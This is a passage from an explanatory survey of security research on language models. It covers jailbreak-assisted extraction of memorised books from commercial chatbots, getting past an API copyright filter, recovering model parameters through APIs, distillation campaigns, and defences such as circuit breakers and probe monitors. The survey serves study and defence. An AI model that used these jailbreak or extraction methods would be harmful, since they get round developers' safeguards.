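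ChatGPT and the open models therefore both memorised training data, but the open models lacked the particular weakness that exposed it in ChatGPT. Studying the open models was a good way to learn about memorisation, and it also showed that larger models and those trained for longer tended to leak more, but it did not reveal ChatGPT's weakness.

### Whole books from four commercial models

The passages from ChatGPT were mostly short. The longest, a website's terms of service, had just over 4,000 characters. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025.

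The researchers chose most of their 13 books because Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had memorised them heavily in the earlier study of 200 books. This was a sensible use of a surrogate, but it means the results don't represent books in general.

The researchers gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that kept trying until it succeeded.

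To score the output, Ahmed and colleagues look for stretches of words that match the book, join stretches separated by very small differences and discard any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The passages must also appear in the same order as in the book. The score, which they call near-verbatim recall, is the number of matching words left, m, divided by the number of words in the book:

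recall = m / (words in the book)

If a model reproduces 60,000 words of an 80,000-word novel in long passages, and another 15,000 in scattered 50-word fragments, its recall is 60,000/80,000, or 75%, because only the long passages count. The score is deliberately strict and probably misses some memorised text.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost excludes the first step.

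| Model | Recall | Jailbreak attempts | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but recall was 10% or less in most of the experiments. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

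Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, chose those that recovered the most text and generally report the best single run, so the table cannot be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. It sometimes granted a request that it had refused earlier, and starting from other chapters could reveal more memorised text.

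The system-level safeguards were uneven too. Google's API sometimes withheld Gemini's answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers got past this filter. They could often make hundreds of requests for the next part of a book without meeting any safeguard.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue its opening, so the researchers did not calculate recall. The control covered only one book and only the first step of the test. But the researchers gave the models no more than a sentence or two of each of the other books, and coincidence does not plausibly explain thousands of matching words in a row.

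The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and again allowed 90 days. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since superseded all four, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of their successors. The results show that commercial safeguards could fail to contain memorised books in 2025, but not whether they still would in late 2026.

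### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Fine-tuning can also undo the effects of assistant training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through their developers' services, along with the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. They trained the models to expand summaries of passages into full prose, then tested them on 81 books not in the fine-tuning data.

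Besides the disputed figure of 85–90% of a book, Liu and colleagues report unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors. The researchers conclude that the books were already in the weights and that fine-tuning made them accessible again.

In a critique published in September 2026, Cooper accepts the long passages and the general point that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. To support the general point, Cooper cites a 2024 experiment in which colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens.

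The figure of 85–90% is different because it includes matches as short as five words. All the scattered fragments in the example of the 80,000-word novel would count towards it. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the score was between 20% and 51% even though no output contained more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

Hints in the prompt make short matches even harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues discount any run of five words that also appears in the summary, but a model can rearrange the summary's words. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a late-night decision to go to the marsh. A model might then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book without any memorisation.

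Cooper's third objection is that Liu and colleagues did not test unseen books. They did run a different control, in which they fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books. In the abstract of the conference version, they called the result "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after this training, up from 6.3% before any fine-tuning. Its longest match in a single output was 18 words both times. The score tripled without any sign that the model was reciting longer passages, which is strong evidence that five-word matches measure something besides memorisation.

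Cooper also estimates that the tests on GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. The tests produced fragments, possibly out of order, and producing them requires a copy of the book to write the summaries. For a similar sum, Ahmed and colleagues got nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude in the right order. Cooper co-wrote that study and the 2023 ChatGPT study, so isn't neutral, but readers can check most of the objections against the figures Liu and colleagues report.

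#### The November revision

Liu and colleagues revised their paper on 6 November 2026. The new version doesn't cite Cooper's critique, but it includes material relevant to each of the main objections. It breaks down the coverage scores by match length, and its abstract now says that fine-tuning on synthetic text yields far less memorised text, rather than almost none.

One new test estimates how many five-word matches arise by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books, an average of 0.9% of one book matched the other. When they compared a book with the fine-tuned models' outputs for an unrelated book, the average was 11.1%. In the main experiments, the averages were 35.2% for books by the author whose work was used in fine-tuning and 48.5% for books by other authors.

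The gap makes it unlikely that coincidence explains most of the coverage. But 11.1% is nearly a third of 35.2%, so coincidence can't be ignored. The test also doesn't account for hints in the summaries, because a summary of one book contains no clues to the wording of an unrelated one. However, the models had probably trained on these books, so some of the 11.1% could itself be memorised text.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues examined the hints directly. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match the model produced. This supports their case for the long passages, which Cooper doesn't dispute. It is much weaker evidence about the short matches, since a summary could supply enough words for dozens of five-word matches without affecting the longest one. The revision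 still has no test on books published after the models' training, which would address both coincidence and hints.

#### Whether the three models memorised the same text

Liu and colleagues claim that all three models had memorised the same parts of the same books. The models' scores for each book were closely correlated (r ≥ 0.90), and the words they reproduced overlapped almost as much as those in repeated samples from a single model. The researchers attribute this to shared training data and call the vulnerability industry-wide.

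Shared data is a plausible cause. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in at least one of two well-known pirated collections, and popular books had higher scores. However, the agreement was measured with the same five-word matches. All three models also worked from the same summaries, so they would probably have produced some of the same phrases even if they had memorised nothing. The study of 200 books used much stricter matching and found large differences between open-weight models of similar size. Comparing only long passages would better test whether the three models memorised so much of the same text.

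The paper's experiment on an open-weight model is easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model scored 92.0% and reproduced up to 2,680 words of a book. Assistant training reduced the score to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Cooper's objections could apply to the exact percentages, but not to the 2,680-word passage. The pattern also fits what Nasr and colleagues had found by comparing ChatGPT with the Instruct model. With Llama, the researchers could test the base model, whereas OpenAI had never released GPT-3.5's base model.

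## Model extraction: learning a closed model's parameters or behaviour through its API

An API can also reveal information about the model itself. Model extraction includes learning a model's parameters and copying its behaviour. A person can copy the behaviour without learning any of the weights.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish two standards for judging a copy. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some kind of task. A copy with high fidelity gives nearly the same output as the original for every input. Suppose a closed model and its copy each get 80 of 100 exam questions right. They are equally accurate, but if they get none of the same questions wrong, they disagree on 40.

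Anyone who wants to study the original model's weaknesses on a copy needs fidelity, because the copy must fail where the original fails, while accuracy is enough for a competitor who wants a good product.

### How outputs reveal a model's width

Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it has reduced everything it has read to a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width, h. A final layer then turns the hidden state into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

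z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state, and W is a weight matrix with one row for each token and h columns. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, h. Llama 1 65B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. It calculates 32,000 logits from 8,192 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

A toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its final layer turns two hidden numbers, a and b, into logits of a, b, a + b and a − b for the four tokens.

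| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third row is twice the first row plus the second. Any further prompt would also produce a row that is a mixture of the first two. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, equal to the model's width.

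The rank cannot exceed the width, and with enough varied prompts the two are almost always equal. This follows from the design of the final layer, which nearly all language models share, so it doesn't depend on how a company trained its model. The vulnerability is therefore a much clearer example of a shared one than most jailbreaks are. Whether outsiders can exploit it still depends on how much information the API returns.

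### Checking the method on open models

Carlini and colleagues first measured the widths of six open-weight models, for which they could look up the right answer:

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Llama 1 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Llama 1 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

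Five of the six measurements were within one dimension of the true width. The error for GPT-2 Small was larger, but the researchers had its weights and could find out why. The model has 768 hidden dimensions, but its outputs effectively occupy only 757, which the method had measured correctly.

If GPT-2 Small had been a closed model, the researchers would have reported a width of 757 and had no way of discovering the discrepancy. They used the open models to check their measuring method against known widths. Unlike the use of surrogates in jailbreak research, this did not require assuming that GPT-2 resembled a particular commercial model in its training or safeguards.

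The same outputs also reveal most of the information in the final layer, though never its exact weights. In the toy model, doubling both hidden numbers and halving every weight in the final layer would leave all the outputs unchanged, so no number of queries could show which version the company was running. Carlini and colleagues allowed for differences of this kind when they compared the layers they had recovered from the six open models with the real ones. The errors were about 33 to 670 times smaller than for a layer of random weights.

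### What the researchers learned about commercial models

Commercial APIs didn't return full logits, but some, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, had features that revealed enough for the attack to work. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

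OpenAI approved the work before the researchers recovered any of its models' parameters, and it helped them confirm that the method had worked. The researchers then deleted the data. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, which may have made this cooperation easier than it would be for an independent group. The researchers also informed every other provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

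Carlini and colleagues call their attack the first to recover precise, nontrivial information about the parameters of a commercial language model, but they recovered only a small part of each model. The attack targets the final layer, which in a model the size of Llama 1 65B has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Earlier methods could recover nearly all the weights of small, simple networks, but the researchers explain that these methods don't scale to commercial language models, which are far larger, contain more complicated components and accept only tokens as input.

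The width is still commercially sensitive because it gives a clue to a model's size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, made the same observation at about the same time, and estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 1 7B have the same width, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have had about seven billion parameters, but the width alone can't establish this because models of equal width can differ in their number of layers and in other ways that affect their size.

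### Auditing a provider with the same leak

Finlayson and colleagues would prefer providers to leave the leak open, because customers can use it to check which model they are paying for. In the toy model, the logit of token 3 is always the sum of the logits of tokens 1 and 2, and the logit of token 4 is their difference. Another model would almost certainly follow different rules, so the set of outputs a model's rules allow, which Finlayson and colleagues call its image, works as a signature.

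A customer could record a model's signature and check later outputs against it. If the outputs no longer fit the signature, the final layer has changed, so the provider has probably retrained or replaced the model. If the answer to an old prompt has changed but still fits the signature, the final layer is probably the same and the provider has changed something else, such as the hidden instructions that come before the prompt.

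Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on open models, using checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). They matched outputs with high accuracy to the model that produced them. With only closed models, they would have had no independent record of which version produced each output.

This kind of audit could have helped the researchers who tested ChatGPT on mathematics without knowing which version was answering. It could also expose a company that sells someone else's open-weight model as its own. But it can't show whether an update made the model safer or more dangerous, so researchers would still have to repeat their tests after each update.

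Customers need much the same information to audit a model as attackers need to extract it. Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious way to hide a model's signature without drastically changing its architecture or making the API much less useful. OpenAI and Google have protected some trade secrets by restricting their APIs, but this has probably also made silent updates harder to detect.

### Copying behaviour through distillation

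Distillation works with ordinary text answers, so restricting access to logits doesn't prevent it. The distiller collects the teacher model's answers to many prompts, then trains the student model to make those answers more probable, using the same −log p loss as in pretraining. The student may differ from the teacher in size and design, and its parameters reveal little about the teacher's. The distiller usually wants the student to be accurate on particular tasks, not to match the teacher on every input.

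According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model without permission is controversial. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation and defines it as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

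The most valuable outputs seem to be reasoning traces, the working that many recent models write out before they answer. Anthropic and OpenAI normally show customers only a summary. Anthropic tested how much difference this makes by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, a student trained on the full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

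The student therefore scored 8.6 percentage points higher with the full traces than with the summaries. The summaries may still have taught it a lot, but measuring their contribution would require comparing 71.8% with the student's score before it saw any of Claude's outputs.

According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI reports a similar result for cybersecurity. In its experiment, students trained from the same base model did better when they learned from exact reasoning traces than from summaries and final answers.

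### Testing defences with open teachers and students

Researchers can test ways to deter distillation in experiments where they control both the teacher and student models. They alter an open-weight teacher's reasoning traces, then train one student on the altered traces and another on the originals. A defence succeeds if the first student performs worse than the second and the teacher's answers remain as useful to legitimate customers.

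*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that the best existing defences against distillation significantly weaken the teacher model as well as the student, which makes them impractical. One of its proposals is to have an assistant model rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) consider a further requirement, that distillers shouldn't be able to tell that a company has altered the traces. A distiller who recognises the altered traces can avoid training on them.

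A company can put patterns called watermarks in its model's outputs and later look for them in a suspected student model. The rewriting study also reports that most existing watermarks raise false alarms often enough for a guilty company to plausibly deny the accusation.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of a test's positive results wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 100 models on the market are unauthorised students of one teacher, and a test detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other models. On average, it will flag nine students and 4.5 other models, so a third of its positive results will be wrong. Researchers with open students can measure the false-alarm rate because they know which models were trained on the teacher's outputs. The developer of a suspected commercial model usually keeps that information secret.

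In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) criticise most experiments of this kind for evaluating the student immediately after distillation. A real developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Some defences that had seemed effective failed after this additional training. The researchers conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct even an approximate version of the original model's reasoning.

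Javaheri and colleagues report that student models trained on data easily available from current APIs improved as much as those trained on full hidden traces. If they are right, Anthropic's comparison of full traces with summaries may overstate how much protection summaries give. OpenAI's experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that its students also received some reinforcement learning, and that those with the exact traces still performed better. But OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and the advantage might have disappeared with more.

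### Anthropic's accusations in February 2026

The public dispute over distillation grew rapidly in 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on its models and those of other leading developers (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

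| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek was the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. In some cases, other AI companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

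The allegations by OpenAI and Anthropic support each other to some extent, as Just Security points out in its analysis of the two disclosures, but they aren't fully independent if companies shared information about the same accounts. Both accusers also compete with the Chinese developers, and Anthropic used its announcement to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. These interests don't make the allegations false, but they are a reason to want evidence that outsiders can examine.

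It is unclear how much the exchanges helped. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total 26 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but it would be a lot for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and act as an assistant.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation are uneven. Data from a leading model can greatly improve a skill that a developer has no established way to train. But the article describes most distillation as fairly benign, because developers often use another company's model to process and refine data they already have. Fortune (2026) also questioned how to distinguish the alleged misconduct from standard industry practice.

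### The dispute over Kimi K3

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, welcomed the memorandum as a first step and warned that Chinese developers keep the gains from each American model they distil.

The most heated argument followed Moonshot's July release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal system for distilling American models on a large scale. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

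The dates are good evidence that Moonshot didn't build K3 mainly from Fable's outputs. They are much weaker evidence that it used none of them, because a company could collect data and fine-tune an almost finished model in two weeks. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited original improvements to its architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, acknowledged in the same article that distillation could not account for its performance. But a company can invent a better architecture and also train on a competitor's outputs, so Huang's denial does not settle whether some of K3's training data came from Claude.

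China rejected the accusations and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers were also sceptical, citing a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

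### The September advisory and OpenAI's account

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made much broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and repeat the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

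Some details of the advisory are puzzling. It says DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates don't fit as written. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had publicly released. These problems suggest that readers should be careful about using the lists to establish which model learned from which, though they don't refute the main accusation.

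Reliable lists would help researchers choose surrogates for Claude and other closed models, since distillation can make jailbreaks transfer better from student to teacher.

OpenAI published its own account on 30 September. In early July, it had noticed attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. It has since fixed the flaw, which it says other companies' models share.

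OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons. There is stronger evidence for the flaw than for Moonshot's involvement, because outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August.

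### How well the countermeasures work

Companies have responded by hiding reasoning traces more securely, blocking suspicious requests and closing accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the reduction was in reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be able to collect many ordinary answers.

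A company also can't easily count data taken by people it hasn't detected. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 million tokens a day, of which the company could see 80 million. New defences reduce the visible part to 4 million, a cut of 95%, but don't affect the other 20 million. The total falls to 24 million, a cut of only 76%. This problem may not affect Anthropic's real figure much, but outsiders can't check.

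In November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its testers tried to make models reveal protected reasoning from earlier prompts. O'Shei reports that they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Because OpenAI ran the attacks itself, it knew how many had succeeded, so undetected distillers can't distort the result. However, the test measures resistance only to the attacks OpenAI thought of, and real distillers may find others.

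OpenAI says it closes thousands of accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands in total, some less than two hours after an attack began. 许 reports that Anthropic has given up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying customers. Anthropic argues that other developers need similar defences, because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model.

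Defences against extraction also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says its system for detecting attempts to obtain hidden reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. That could still mean almost 10,000 mistakes for every 10 million legitimate requests, and Anthropic now charges for blocked requests. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following its instructions.

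Researchers who study closed models may be mistaken for distillers. Anthropic lists very large numbers of requests, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus as typical signs of distillation, and many studies of jailbreaks and memorised training data look much the same. The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company did this to a researcher by mistake, the study would measure the altered answers instead of the model's normal behaviour, and the researcher might never find out.

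## Defences developed and tested on open models

OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the leak, so research on model extraction directly changed commercial products. The benefits of jailbreak and memorisation research to defenders are harder to trace. Researchers may have invented a defence on open models or only tested it there, or a commercial developer may have adopted it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. A paper showing that a defence works on a small Llama model supports the first two at most.

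### Training against attacks

The most direct defence against jailbreaks is adversarial training. The developer generates attacks on the model, pairs each one with the answer the model should have given (usually a refusal) and trains the model on these examples. The developer then attacks the updated model and repeats the cycle. Ideally, this would find the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst possible attack:

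min_θ E_x [ max_a L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here x is a harmful request, a(x) is the same request turned into an attack, E_x is the average over requests, and L is low when the model refuses. The formula covers every possible attack, but developers can train only on the attacks they find. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), developers assume that training on a varied set of attacks will also protect against new ones.

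Training a model to refuse plain harmful requests does not reliably protect it against jailbreaks. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models this way and then attacked them with an automated jailbreak. The attack's success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama-3-8B and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna-13B, but stayed at about 61% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers target the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer, whatever the request looked like. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the method, which compares the model during training with a frozen copy of the original. Both process the same text, and the training program compares their internal activity, r for the model in training and r₀ for the original. The loss depends on whether the text is harmful:

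harmful text: max(0, cos(r, r₀))

harmless text: ‖r − r₀‖²

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" (2024) describes a defence that changes a model's internal activity on harmful text. Training lowers the cosine similarity between this activity and the original model's from 1, where the two sets of numbers point in the same direction, towards 0, where they are at right angles. The model then produces a refusal or nonsense instead of a useful answer. Training keeps the activity on harmless text as it was. Developing this method required access to the model's internals, which an ordinary API does not provide. The paper reports that Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and related protections, produced roughly a hundred times less harmful output under strong attacks.

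A later test of circuit breakers was less encouraging. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) added them to two open-weight models and attacked the models with a program that learned from its earlier attempts. They also tested an addition of their own, honeypot training, which teaches a model that if it does fail, it should give an answer that looks harmful but is useless rather than one that would help an attacker. The table shows how often the attacks produced an answer that a strict judge model rated usable.

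| Defence | Llama-3 8B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 60.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.7% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers and honeypot training | 20.0% | 8.3% |

Circuit breakers reduced usable answers by about 81% on Llama but only 26% on Qwen, a model of the same size. Honeypot training then helped Qwen a great deal but made Llama worse. Simko and colleagues had chosen the settings using a different type of attack, and they think the Llama setting was too strong for the attack used here.

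The choice of judge mattered even more than the choice of model. A more lenient judge counted 98% of the attacks on Llama with circuit breakers as successful, while the strict judge counted 12.7%. Human raters supported the strict judge's finding on Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the usefulness of Qwen's answers at an average of 1.95 with circuit breakers alone and 0.84 with honeypot training added.

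Honeypot training lowered scores on standard benchmarks by at most about 1.5 percentage points. But those benchmarks contain plainly harmless questions, so they are weak evidence of how a model responds to a chemistry student whose question only sounds dangerous.

### Monitors that read internal activity

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and watch its internal activity for signs of misuse. The usual tool is a probe, a very small classifier. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the internal activity x by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

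p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training on labelled examples sets w and b. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed x to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate monitor would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

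Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every conversation while Claude is writing. If the score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier scores the request and answer together. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, this kind of combination worked better than either part alone, probably because probes and ordinary classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

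Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. They compared four successive systems:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Queries refused |
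|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average. If discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference between the last system and the two before it could easily be due to chance.

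Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in enough detail. That is encouraging, but the bounty programme found none for the third system either, and experts outside the programme found one.

The refusal rate of 0.05% includes correct refusals, so at most five in every 10,000 queries were wrongly refused. Anthropic measured it in December 2025 in a shadow deployment on real traffic. An earlier published version had refused 0.38% of queries. A few users can still be refused often when the average is low. Cunningham and colleagues found that an earlier probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biologists sent 1% of all queries and received all the refusals, 5% of their queries would be refused.

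In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and say the results informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. Their best system used a full language model only when the probe's result was inconclusive. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and needed the language model for less than 10% of requests.

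Anthropic developed its monitor on Claude and Google worked mainly on Gemini, so neither defence was invented on open models. The linear probe itself dates from 2016, before modern chatbots, and Google built on newer probe designs from other published research. Research on closed models can also produce tools for open ones. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates internal activity into text to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, then published versions of the tool for popular open models.

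Developers may come to depend more on such monitors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic is increasingly concerned that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make text-only monitors less effective.

### Removing duplicates and the Goldfish loss

An output filter can stop a chatbot from reciting a book, but the book remains in the weights. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate texts from the training data before pretraining. Software finds passages that are identical or nearly so and keeps one copy of each. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that models recited passages more accurately the more often they had seen them, and that larger models did so more than smaller ones.

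Removing duplicates can't prevent all memorisation. A famous paragraph may appear in thousands of reviews and essays that are otherwise different, and deleting them all would waste useful text. Models also memorise some passages that appear only once, as Barmina and colleagues found with Comma.

The Goldfish loss, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced, changes the training calculation instead of the data. It leaves some tokens out of the usual pretraining loss:

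loss = −(1/|G|) Σ_{i in G} log p_i

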